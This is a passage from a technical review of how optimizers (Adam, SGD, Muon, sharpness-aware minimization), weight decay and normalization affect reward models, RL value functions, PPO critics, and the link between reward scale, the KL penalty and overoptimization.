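The largest experiment on optimizers and distribution shift predates most work on reward models. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained more than 20,000 image and text classifiers. They compared two adaptive optimizers, Adam and RMSProp, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and two variants that add momentum, a running average of past gradients. Adam turns into SGD with momentum when ε is large enough, so they tuned ε only within a range that kept Adam adaptive.

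In a comparison of each optimizer's best model, a better fit can look like better generalization. Naganuma and colleagues therefore grouped the models by in-distribution accuracy and compared out-of-distribution accuracy within each group. Among models with high in-distribution accuracy, SGD with momentum did better than Adam on 11 of 12 tasks. When they instead compared each optimizer's best out-of-distribution score, the non-adaptive optimizers did better on 10 of 12. The next table gives some of these best scores, which are upper limits on what a developer could expect because the models were chosen on the test data.

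| Task | Network | Best non-adaptive | Best adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, by group mentioned | DistilBERT | 60.1% | 46.8% |
| Ratings from Amazon reviews | DistilBERT | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| Objects on new backgrounds | ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| Objects in a new visual style (PACS) | ResNet-50 | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| Objects in a new visual style (PACS) | Vision transformer | 91.8% | 91.3% |
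| Coloured digits | Small convolutional network | 40.6% | 89.3% |

The coloured digits are the exception on both measures. In that dataset, a digit's colour predicts its label during training, but the relationship reverses in the test set. Models trained with non-adaptive optimizers learned the colour rule, while those trained with adaptive optimizers memorized the training examples instead. This overfitting helped only because it made them less dependent on a colour rule that no longer held.

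The two DistilBERT tasks are the closest to reward modelling, because DistilBERT is a pretrained transformer that processes text. One has the largest gap in favour of non-adaptive optimizers, at 13 points, and the other has a gap of 1.4 points. Two tasks are too few to predict how the choice of optimizer would affect a reward model. Naganuma and colleagues tried AdamW on only a few tasks, and their text models were far smaller than today's.

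Later results suggest that the ranking of Adam and SGD depends on the architecture. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SGD produced a more robust ResNet-18 than AdamW, while AdamW produced a more robust vision transformer. Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of their language-model experiments because it does not train GPT-style models effectively. The finding on 11 of 12 tasks is a reason to try SGD with momentum on a reward model, but it is weak evidence that SGD will generalize better there.

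### Muon and the features a base model learns

Ruan and colleagues pretrained networks from scratch with each optimizer, tuning the learning rate separately for each. They then tested the image classifiers on corrupted photographs and the language models on text with typing errors. The table gives accuracy for images and perplexity for text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

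| Network and test | Adam or AdamW | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, corrupted images | 28.5% | 31.9% | 32.2% |
| Vision transformer, corrupted images | 54.1% | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), typing errors | 39.7 | – | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium (354 million parameters), typing errors | 33.6 | – | 31.9 |

The first three rows are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of at most 0.3, and the last row comes from a single run per optimizer. Muon also did better on new tasks. After fine-tuning with Adam on the Alpaca instruction data, the Muon-pretrained GPT-2 model reached a perplexity of 15.1 and the Adam-pretrained one 16.3. This difference is less certain because the standard deviations were 0.6 and 0.8.

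These comparisons match the training budget, whereas Naganuma and colleagues matched in-distribution accuracy. Muon generally trains faster than AdamW, so its models may do better on corrupted text only because they predict all text better. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. It compares the losses of language models pretrained on the same data with six optimizers, using thousands of separate validation batches. After 10,000 updates, the difference between the Adam and Muon losses was nearly constant across batches, at about 0.07, so the choice of optimizer had little effect on which batches were relatively hard.

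On text with typing errors, the perplexities from Ruan and colleagues correspond to a loss 0.047 lower for Muon at the smaller size and 0.052 lower at the larger. Both differences are smaller than the 0.07 difference on ordinary text. The two papers used different training runs, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they provide little evidence that Muon makes language models more robust beyond improving their overall fit.

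When Zhang and colleagues trained one model on web text and another on code or scientific papers, the relative losses no longer matched, even with the same optimizer. The near-constant shift between optimizers also weakened on validation text far from the training data and did not appear on random tokens. On very unfamiliar inputs, where a reward model is most likely to fail, optimizers might therefore differ in more than overall fit.

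Ruan and colleagues also offer a theory in which Muon has an advantage at equal loss. Each class in their model has one feature that it shares with related classes, as a beagle does with other dogs, and one feature of its own. An optimizer can lower the loss by learning mostly the shared features, but then it separates related classes poorly. If the two kinds of feature are equally strong and each group has eight related classes, Muon separates the groups three times as strongly as the classes within them, and Adam nine times as strongly. Muon's more even separation gives it a larger average margin at any given training loss.

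The same tendency causes the error in the quality and length example. Muon gives weaker features more influence, which helps when they carry real information and hurts when they are shortcuts. A reward model's preference data contain both kinds, so the theory does not predict whether Muon would help or hurt overall.

### Switching optimizer for fine-tuning

Most reward models start from a base model pretrained with AdamW, so a developer who wants to try Muon usually has to switch optimizers. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, tested whether switching hurts performance. They pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter language models with seven mixtures of AdamW and Muon updates, then fine-tuned each model on instruction data with each of the same seven mixtures. They used three seeds for each of the 49 combinations and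 averaged the scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can choose the fine-tuning optimizer largely independently of the pretraining one. They found no consistent benefit from using the same optimizer in both stages. Compared with what the separate effects of the two stages predict, AdamW in both scored 0.2 points lower and Muon in both scored 0.2 points higher. Switching optimizers hurt performance when they continued pretraining at a single fixed learning rate, but not once they tuned the rate for each combination.

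Their results after longer pretraining fit that conclusion less well. The table gives the average benchmark scores.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned with AdamW | Fine-tuned with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 24 billion tokens | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Muon, 24 billion tokens | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| AdamW, 193 billion tokens | 22.0 | 21.9 |
| Muon, 193 billion tokens | 24.7 | 27.6 |

With 193 billion tokens, fine-tuning with Muon added 2.9 points to the Muon-pretrained model and nothing to the AdamW-pretrained one. Scores varied by only 0.2 to 0.4 points between fine-tuning seeds, so variation in fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. One unusual pretraining run still could, because those seeds do not cover variation in pretraining.

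The choice of optimizer made little difference for publicly released models, which had been pretrained with AdamW for much longer. Muon raised the average for Llama 2 7B by 3.0 points, but across five Qwen models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, its effect ranged from −0.4 to +0.8 points. If reward models behave similarly, switching to Muon for a modern base model would change accuracy by less than a point, much less than changing the base model or dataset can.

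Benchmark averages may miss forgetting, which could matter more for reward models. Zhao and colleagues measured it as the rise in loss on pretraining text during fine-tuning. More Muon updates in fine-tuning generally increased forgetting, and using the same optimizer for pretraining and fine-tuning reduced it. A reward model may need the forgotten features for unfamiliar prompts, so a mismatched optimizer could lower out-of-distribution accuracy without changing held-out accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested this on a reward model.

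### Learning rates in optimizer comparisons

A new optimizer can appear better because its learning rate suits the task better. Ruan, Lin and colleagues examined this in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) by training Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation that gives a reward only at the end of a task. With one training method, the smallest policy's success rate late in training was 29 per cent with AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 55 per cent with Muon at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

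AdamW's learning rate was also tuned for the 3-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the results with GraphGPO, which assigns credit to individual actions. Average success over the whole run reflects how quickly the policy learned.

| Optimizer and learning rate | Average success over the run | Success late in training |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 10⁻⁶ | 0.792 | 0.945 |
| AdamW, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.853 | 0.940 |
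| Muon, 10⁻⁵ | 0.804 | 0.930 |
| Muon, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.856 | 0.936 |

Average success was 0.064 higher with Muon at the higher learning rate than with AdamW at its default rate. Tripling AdamW's rate reduced the difference to 0.003. Late in training, all four policies were about equally successful.

Ruan, Lin and colleagues also found that Muon at the higher learning rate changed the hidden weight matrices 3.53 times as much per step as AdamW. When they scaled Muon's updates down to AdamW's size, its advantage in late success disappeared. Larger steps therefore account for much of the gain. Tuning AdamW's learning rate did not always help. With another training method, rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above eliminated nearly all of the smallest policy's success. Muon seems to tolerate larger steps, which is useful but different from learning better features.

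Recommender systems rank products much as reward models rank responses. *MuonRec* (Shan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that training recommenders with Muon instead of Adam improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 12.6 per cent on average. The changes ranged from −0.5 to 53.6 per cent, and recommenders built on Qwen2.5 language models improved by 3 to 9 per cent. The Muon models had more tuning in total, because Shan and colleagues kept the tuned Adam settings for the output layers and then ran a further search for Muon. They tested on later purchases by the same users, so the results do not cover a major distribution shift.

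### No direct comparison on reward models

No published experiment appears to have trained the same language reward model with different optimizers and compared the results on unfamiliar data. The available evidence comes from classifiers, base models, recommenders and policies, each of which differs from a reward model in loss, data or training length.

A direct test could train reward models from one base model with AdamW, SGD with momentum and Muon, using AdamW for the scalar head in the Muon runs. Each optimizer would need several seeds and its own learning-rate search, with the same number of trials for each. The experimenter should compare checkpoints with equal held-out accuracy, as Naganuma and colleagues did, and record how much the weights changed. If AdamW with larger steps gives the same result as Muon, the learning rate is the simpler explanation.

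### Sharpness-aware training

Some methods change how an existing optimizer computes its gradient. Sharpness-aware minimization, which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. It minimizes

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of loss(θ + δ)

where θ is the vector of all the weights, δ is a small change to them and ρ limits its size. At each update, the method computes the gradient, moves a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and computes a second gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies the second gradient with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. This roughly doubles the computation. The hope is that a solution in a flat region of the loss depends less on the details of the training data.

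For one pair and a linear head on frozen features, the worst change to the weights points directly against the difference between the hidden states. The sharpness-aware loss is then

−log σ(margin − ρ·‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖)

This is the margin loss from the previous section, with a required gap that grows with the distance between the hidden states. In the boiling-point example, that distance is 1.04, so with ρ = 0.05 the effective margin falls from 0.8 to 0.748 and the loss rises from 0.371 to 0.387.

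The formula gives some reason for caution because it still rewards larger margins without limit, so it does not stop score inflation. Yang and colleagues also got inconsistent results with an ordinary margin loss. Sharpness-aware training could behave differently in a full network, where it also perturbs the layers beneath the head and uses one perturbation for a whole batch.

As with Muon, there seems to be no direct test of sharpness-aware minimization on a language reward model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the idea to DPO instead. Naganuma and colleagues tried sharpness-aware training on only a few of their tasks.

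*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) defines sharpness in image reward models by how much small changes to an image alter its score, whereas Foret and colleagues' method concerns changes to the weights. Greater sharpness correlated with lower human preference, at −0.80 for the PickScore reward model and −0.67 for ImageReward. The proposed remedy leaves the reward model's training unchanged. While fine-tuning the image generator, it replaces each image's score with the lowest score among nearby images, so the generator gains less from a narrow peak in the reward.

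## Value functions in reinforcement learning

Among learned critics, value functions show some of the largest measured effects of weight decay, Adam's ε and normalization. Value functions usually train for far longer than reward models, on targets that keep changing, so settings that suit them may not suit reward models.

### Targets built from predictions

A value function Q(s, a) predicts the total future reward after taking action a in state s. In an Atari game, the state is the recent screen images and the action is a joystick move. A discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes each later reward count slightly less. Training uses recorded steps, each consisting of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. It minimizes the square of the temporal-difference (TD) error:

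(r + γ·Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

Here Q̄ is the target network, an older copy of the value function that training periodically refreshes, and a′ is the action the policy would take next. Only r in the target comes from the environment, and the rest is the network's own prediction. Training on such targets is called bootstrapping.

Unlike a reward model's labels, which stay fixed throughout a run, a value function's targets change whenever the target network or the policy changes. The data also change, because a better policy reaches new states and adds them to the replay buffer, which stores past steps for training. If the action a′ is not in the buffer, the target depends on a prediction that no observed reward has corrected.

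### How an overestimate spreads

Suppose a state offers three actions, each truly worth 1, and the network scores them 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8. The errors average zero, but the policy picks the first action because it has the highest score. If the step leading to this state had no reward and the discount factor is 0.99, that step's target becomes 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287 instead of 0.99. Training on this target passes the overestimate back to that step, and later updates pass it to earlier ones.

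Overestimation grows with the number of actions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest estimate among three equally good actions is too high by 0.17 on average, and the highest among 18 is too high by 0.36. Best-of-n sampling similarly favors responses whose reward the model overestimates, but those errors do not become training labels for other responses.

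An agent that is still collecting data can discover the overrated action's true value by trying it, but an agent trained on a fixed dataset can't. The error can then grow, because a network uses the same weights for many predictions. For example, suppose a value function has one weight w and predicts w for the current step and w times a feature f for the next one. All true values are zero, but w starts at 0.1. The table shows w after 100 gradient steps of size 0.1, with the target computed from the current w.

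| Next step's feature f | Does the next step have its own training target? | Weight after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No | 0.012 |
| 1.5 | No | 11.4 |
| 1.5 | Yes, its observed return of 0 | Practically 0 |

In the second row, raising the current prediction raises its target by more, so the prediction never reaches it. In the last row, training on the next step's own target brings the shared weight back down.

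In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast in real networks (this is not the Kumar group that studied image classifiers). They trained value functions on 1 per cent of another agent's experience in two Atari games. When the targets were observed returns, or used only next actions recorded in the data, the hidden features of successive steps stayed fairly dissimilar. When the targets used newly sampled next actions, the features grew steadily more aligned or larger, even though those actions came from the same policy as the data. The problem therefore required both bootstrapping and next actions missing from the data.

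Their explanation concerns which of many equally good solutions noisy gradient descent settles on. In ordinary regression, the noise favours solutions with small gradients. With bootstrapping, under a simple assumption about the noise, the quantity that training tends to lower is

Σ ‖∇Q(s, a)‖² − γ·Σ ∇Q(s, a)·∇Q(s′, a′)

The second term favours similar gradients at successive steps. The last layer's gradient is the feature vector φ, so the features become more alike. The DR3 penalty counteracts this by adding a multiple of Σ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) to the loss. The next table shows its effect on two methods for learning from fixed data: CQL, which penalizes high values for unfamiliar actions, and REM, which uses an ensemble. The normalized scores are averaged over 17 Atari games and the full length of a long training run, so they reflect stability as well as peak performance.

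| Data used | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of the experience | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10% | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The DR3 penalty helped in every case, although performance still fell from its peak in some runs. DR3 has no direct equivalent for reward models, because their training does not link successive steps through a target.

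### Weight decay in a long Atari run

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, varied 12 kinds of setting for two Atari agents, with five seeds per configuration on each of 26 games. One agent, Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), was designed to learn from only 100,000 actions, but the researchers also trained it for 10 million actions (40 million frames). In these longer runs, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the best average score, 0.5 the second best, and the standard value of 0 the fourth best. On Gopher, a weight decay of 0.5 raised the score fivefold compared with no decay.

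These values would have almost no effect in a typical reward-model run, where AdamW's decay leaves a fraction exp(−ηλT) of each starting weight after T steps with learning rate η and decay coefficient λ. DER uses a default learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and updates its network after every action.

| Run | Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | Updates T | ηλT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reward model | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
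| DER, 100,000 actions | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 |
| DER, 40 million frames | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 10 million | 100 |
| DER, 40 million frames | 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 10 million | 500 |

At ηλT = 100, almost nothing remains of the starting weights. The contribution of any one update also fades to about a third after 100,000 further updates, or 1 per cent of the run. Weight decay could therefore help the network discard what it learned from outdated targets. It also limits how far weights grow. Over 10 million steps in random directions, a weight would typically move by about 0.3 without decay, but only about 0.02 with λ = 0.1.

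These figures assume AdamW's form of decay, but Obando-Ceron and colleagues describe weight decay as a penalty added to the loss, which Adam would rescale along with the gradient. The gradient of a single weight is usually well below 1, so this rescaling would make the decay stronger than the table suggests, and it is already too strong to ignore under AdamW's form.

Raising Adam's ε to 100 times its usual value also helped both agents. DER's default is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and 1.5 × 10⁻² worked best in the long runs. If a weight's gradients are typically about 0.001, this change reduces its steps from 87 to 6 per cent of their size without ε. A lower learning rate would also shrink the steps, so lowering it instead might have produced part of the same gain.

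To measure how well settings transfer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues ranked the values of each setting in every situation. They then took the difference between each value's best and worst rank, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and averaged over the values. A score of 0 means the ranking never changed.

Settings transferred fairly well between the two agents, with every score below 0.5. They mostly did not transfer between data budgets, and the settings that most needed retuning were ε and the number of actions between updates. With 100,000 actions, DER did best with an ε below 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and an update after every action, but in the long runs it did better with the larger ε and an update every six actions.

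Transfer between games was worst. For the second agent, a batch size of 4 was the best choice on four games and the worst on nearly all the others. Part of the difference in scores comes from the measure, because the gap between best and worst rank tends to be wider across 26 games than across two agents or two budgets by chance alone. But complete reversals like the one for batch size are hard to attribute to chance.

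### Regularizers for critics

Training a value function more often on existing data should make better use of scarce experience, but it often harms performance. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested several explanations with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. They trained new agents on the recorded experience of a successful agent to rule out poor data collection, and shuffled the recording to rule out changes in the data over time. In both cases, extra updates still worsened performance on a task in which the agent controls a swimming fish.

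Of the measures Li and colleagues tested, TD error on held-out steps best predicted how well an agent would perform. They used each measure to choose among agents that made 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per environment step. On the fish task, the agent with the lowest held-out TD error had an average rank of 1.36 out of 4 by actual performance, compared with 2.2 to 2.4 for agents chosen by other measures. Across seven tasks the advantage was much smaller, at 1.61 against 1.70 for the next best measure.

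Weight decay worked well on one group of tasks and layer normalization with dropout on another, but no single regularizer was best on every task. (Layer normalization rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread.) Li and colleagues therefore trained several differently regularized agents on the same replay buffer and usually let the one with the lowest held-out TD error act. This gave an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best fixed regularizer. Sharing the buffer matters because TD errors grow with the size of the rewards, so an agent that had learned nothing could have the lowest error on its own data.

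*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 60 versions of SAC on 14 tasks, with ten seeds per configuration. General-purpose regularizers usually did better than methods designed to reduce overestimation, such as taking the lower of two critics' predictions. Layer normalization and spectral normalization, which limits the largest singular value of a weight matrix, even reduced overestimation more than those methods did.

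When the networks were updated frequently, the most reliable method was to reset them periodically, which gives them fresh weights but keeps the replay buffer. Resets did much better than sharpness-aware minimization. Weight decay did little alone but worked well with resets. Results also depended on the task. Layer normalization was essential for controlling a simulated dog but did poorly on robotic manipulation, where spectral normalization did best.

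Newer studies also find large effects from normalization, but it can prevent divergence without improving the policy. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training with an unnormalized critic almost always failed on a peg-insertion task, while two kinds of normalization both worked well. For each of 32 seeds, *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) trained a simulated walker with and without layer normalization in the critic. An automatic check for runaway predictions flagged 17 of the 32 plain runs and none of the normalized ones. But among pairs in which neither run was flagged, the normalized critic led to only about a third of the plain critic's return.

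*FlashSAC* (2026) restricts the weights more tightly than weight decay does, by rescaling each weight vector to length 1 after every update. The reasoning is that growing weights make predictions more variable, and bootstrapping then amplifies the errors.

These studies mainly measured returns on the tasks used for training. They show which settings help a critic learn while its data and targets change, but not how well it would estimate values on an unfamiliar task.

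### Adam when the targets move

Adam's running averages m and v summarize past gradients, which may be a poor guide to new ones after the targets change. With the common settings b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten or so updates and v the last thousand.

Suppose a weight's gradients have settled to random values of about 0.001, so √v is also 0.001. If the target network then changes and the gradient jumps to a steady 0.1, m responds quickly but v lags behind. Within 12 updates, the weight's steps grow to about 6.5 times the learning rate, breaking the usual rule that an Adam step is at most about the learning rate. Learning slows when the gradient instead falls from 0.1 to 0.001, because the first steps are only about 1 per cent of the learning rate and v takes roughly 9,000 updates to adjust.

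Resetting Adam's running averages m and v and its update counter t when the target network changes avoids both problems, because the first step then equals the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient. If t is not reset, Adam does not correct for the averages starting at zero, and the first step is 3.2 times the learning rate.

The drawback of resetting is that v no longer indicates which gradients are noisy, so every weight takes a full step based on one batch. Resetting therefore makes more sense when the target network changes abruptly than when it changes slightly at every update.

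A developer can adapt the averages instead of clearing them. Lowering b₂ to 0.99 reduces the largest step in the example from 6.5 to 2.1 times the learning rate, and setting b₂ equal to b₁ prevents any step from exceeding the learning rate. Raising ε to 1.5 × 10⁻², the best value for DER in the long runs, reduces the largest step to 3.0 times the learning rate. The smaller step may be one reason the larger ε helped, though the Atari experiments don't isolate its effect.

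### The value model in PPO

When developers train a language model with PPO, the value function (often called the value model or critic) predicts the final reward from each partial response. PPO compares the actual outcome with this prediction to determine which tokens to make more likely. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) explain that one-step targets are poorly suited to this setting because the reward model's score arrives only at the last token, so the information would have to travel back through the response one prediction at a time.

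PPO instead blends predictions over many steps, using a parameter λ (unrelated to weight decay). With λ = 0.95, the observed outcome has a weight of only about 0.00004 in the target for a token 200 places from the end. With λ = 1, the target is simply the final reward, so the value model does not bootstrap. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and *T1* (2026), which trains agents to use a computer terminal, both train their value models this way. This keeps the value model's own overestimates out of its targets. The targets still move because, as *TPPO* (2026) explains, the value model estimates the current policy's chance of success, and that policy keeps changing.

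The value model usually starts as a copy of a language model with a new scalar head. In Shen and colleagues' 35-billion-parameter model, this head had only 2,048 weights but accounted for more than 99 per cent of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. The rewards were +1 or −1, so a model that always predicts zero has a loss of 0.5. When the head's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the loss averaged 0.72 over the first 20 updates. With a standard deviation of about 0.0005, it averaged 0.45. Most of this difference had disappeared by the end of pretraining, when the losses were 0.24 and 0.21.

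They also raised the gradient-clipping threshold, the gradient norm above which the software scales down the whole gradient. They reasoned that the head's large gradient was making updates to the layers beneath it too small. Raising the threshold from 1 to 10 reduced the share of clipped updates from 99.7 to 12.5 per cent but left the final loss at 0.20. This is unsurprising if the optimizer was Adam or AdamW, which largely cancel any steady rescaling of the gradient.

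Value models often have a higher learning rate than the policy so that they can keep up with it. Shen and colleagues set the value model's learning rate to five times the policy's, and gave the value model two passes over each batch of responses and the policy one. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for a PPO value model initialized from the policy's weights.

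Many recipes also train the value model before the policy's first update, a step called critic warm-up. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) tested this with image generators and found that it improved the final result. *T1* used one epoch of warm-up, but its comparison with a cold start also changed the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of warm-up.

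*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found that warm-up alone did not keep training stable. All the methods it tested began with 30 warm-up steps, yet ordinary PPO often collapsed later. One cause was the common practice of discarding responses that hit the length limit. Suppose half the responses to a prompt hit the limit and score 0, while the rest average 0.8. The true average is 0.4, but a value model trained only on finished responses learns to predict 0.8. When Zhou and colleagues trained both the policy and the value model without unfinished responses, finished responses improved, but the share of unfinished ones approached 100 per cent.

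Random variation in the rewards caused further trouble. For a linear head, the expected squared gradient is proportional to

(prediction − average reward)² + variance of the reward

As the value model's predictions improve, its loss comes mostly from the variance of the rewards, so prompts with erratic rewards influence the updates most. To correct this, *EasyPPO* divides each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, keeps unfinished responses for the value model and uses smaller batches. On three tasks, its best validation scores were 2 to 15 per cent higher than those of ordinary PPO, but each method was run only once per task.

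The clearest evidence on generalization concerns long responses. Shen and colleagues found that only 5 per cent of the initial policy's responses over 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62 per cent later in training. A value model trained only on the early responses could learn to associate length with failure, which would mislead it as the policy improved. They therefore trained another value model on responses from policies of different strengths. It predicted rewards better early in reinforcement learning, though the gap narrowed as the first model adapted. The final policy trained with it averaged 80.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 79.9 for the policy trained with the first model. This 0.9-point difference may be within the variation between seeds. The broader dataset also had five times as many responses, so variety was not the only difference between the datasets.

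### Which lessons carry over to reward models

The values that worked for DER probably will not carry over to reward models. A weight decay of 0.1 mattered there because the run had 10 million updates at a high learning rate, and a large ε may have helped because the targets kept moving. Neither condition holds for a reward model trained for one epoch on fixed labels. Normalization layers are also less likely to help, because the language model that a reward model is built on already has them, while many of the critics in the robotics studies did not.

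The more relevant finding is that settings transfer poorly between data budgets. This is another reason to retune a reward model's learning rate for each dataset size, which Aouad and colleagues did not do. The Atari results don't show how much a reward model would gain from retuning.

The problem of long responses applies more directly to reward models, which can also learn a rule that fits an early policy's responses and fails on a later one's, whatever the optimizer. Collecting comparisons from policies of different strengths addresses the cause, and is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that training on all the accumulated data worked best. If a developer instead keeps training the same reward model as new labels arrive, its data shift in steps, much as a value function's targets do. Resetting AdamW's averages at the start of each round would then be easy to test.

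## From the reward model to the optimized policy

A training setting can affect the policy by changing how the reward model ranks responses or by changing the reward scale. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the rankings, but reinforcement learning also depends on the scale.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Suppose longer training multiplies every score by a positive constant c and leaves the rankings alone. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

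E[c·r] − β·KL = c·(E[r] − (β/c)·KL)

The factor c in front does not change which policy is best, so the result is the same as with the original scores and a KL coefficient of β/c.

If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the ideal policy's KL divergence from the starting model is s²/(2β²), so doubling the scores quadruples the divergence. If true quality is also normal, with standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ with the score, average quality rises by ρ·s/β, which equals ρ·√(2·KL). The table applies these formulas to two invented reward models.

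| Reward model | Correlation with quality | Spread of scores (s) | KL at β = 0.5 | Quality gain at β = 0.5 | Quality gain at a KL of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Three epochs | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

With the same β, the three-epoch model seems much better. It ranks responses less well, but its larger scores let the policy move further from the reference policy. If the experimenter raises the three-epoch model's β to 1, both policies have a divergence of 0.5 and the one-epoch model gives the better result.

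Experimenters can use best-of-n to separate changes in ranking from changes in reward scale, because it measures only ranking. If two reward models do equally well under best-of-n, and their trained policies differ at the same β but not at the same KL divergence, scale is the likely cause.

The separation is imperfect because best-of-n ignores changes that preserve the order of the scores but stretch the highest ones more than the rest, and these changes affect reinforcement learning. Best-of-n also tests only responses the starting model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from that model.

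### How real training departs from the formula

The equivalence describes the best possible policy, which a real run may never reach. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Wang group behind *HelpSteer2-Preference*) tested how policies approach it. Partway through reinforcement learning, they switched to a reward model that gave more credit for headers, bold text and lists, and trained for another 400 steps. The table shows how much formatting this added to the average response, compared with a control reward model.

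| KL coefficient β | Elements added per step at first | Elements added eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.150 | 7.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.122 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.137 | 3.9 |

According to the formula, raising β fourfold should cut the eventual change to a quarter. It fell only to about half, as if something else in training added roughly 0.0065 to β. Wang and colleagues found no such extra term after a similar change that lowered the credit for formatting, so its source is unclear.

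The policy's initial speed hardly depended on β, but it can depend on the reward scale. Early in training, doubling the scores doubles the gradient, so under plain gradient descent the policy moves twice as fast. AdamW cancels most of a uniform change in the gradient's size, so whether larger scores speed up learning depends partly on the policy's optimizer.

### What reward normalization changes

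Many developers rescale the scores before using them. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of responses removes a uniform factor c, but rescaling several reward models with the same constants does not. Wang and colleagues used shared constants in their main experiment, and the spread of scores within a prompt still differed between reward models by a factor of up to 1.56.

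Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This removes c even if c differs between prompts. However, rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 then have the same effect as rewards of 5 and −5, so the policy may learn from noise on prompts where all the responses are about equally good.

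If the software subtracts the KL penalty from the score before it normalizes, c no longer affects the size of the update, but it still affects the balance between the score and the penalty. No form of normalization corrects errors in how the reward model ranks responses.

### The overoptimization curve

The best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted in 2022, d·(a − b·d), has a counterpart for reinforcement learning. With d again as the square root of the KL divergence, it is

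gold score = d·(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). In the normal example above, quality rises by √2·ρ·d, so a = √2·ρ and b = 0. A positive b therefore measures how much worse the reward model gets as the policy moves into unfamiliar responses.

Uniformly rescaling a reward model's scores mainly changes where the policy ends up on the curve of gold score against KL divergence, whereas improving its rankings changes the curve. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and acted much like early stopping, though they cautioned that this might depend on other settings. If this finding holds generally, rescaling the scores cannot raise the curve's peak, but it can make the policy stop short of the peak or overshoot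 it.

They also found that a and b changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Their relationship to the amount of preference data was less regular, and they did not give a formula for it.

### How the gain grows with data

Aouad and colleagues proposed such a formula in September 2026. They argue that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence allowed.

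Their theory treats the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is about σ·√(2·log N) above average. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and only a share p of them suit a given prompt, so the data help the policy choose among about 2pM responses. A KL budget of K limits it to the equivalent of choosing among e^K. Whichever limit is tighter determines the largest possible gain:

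gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

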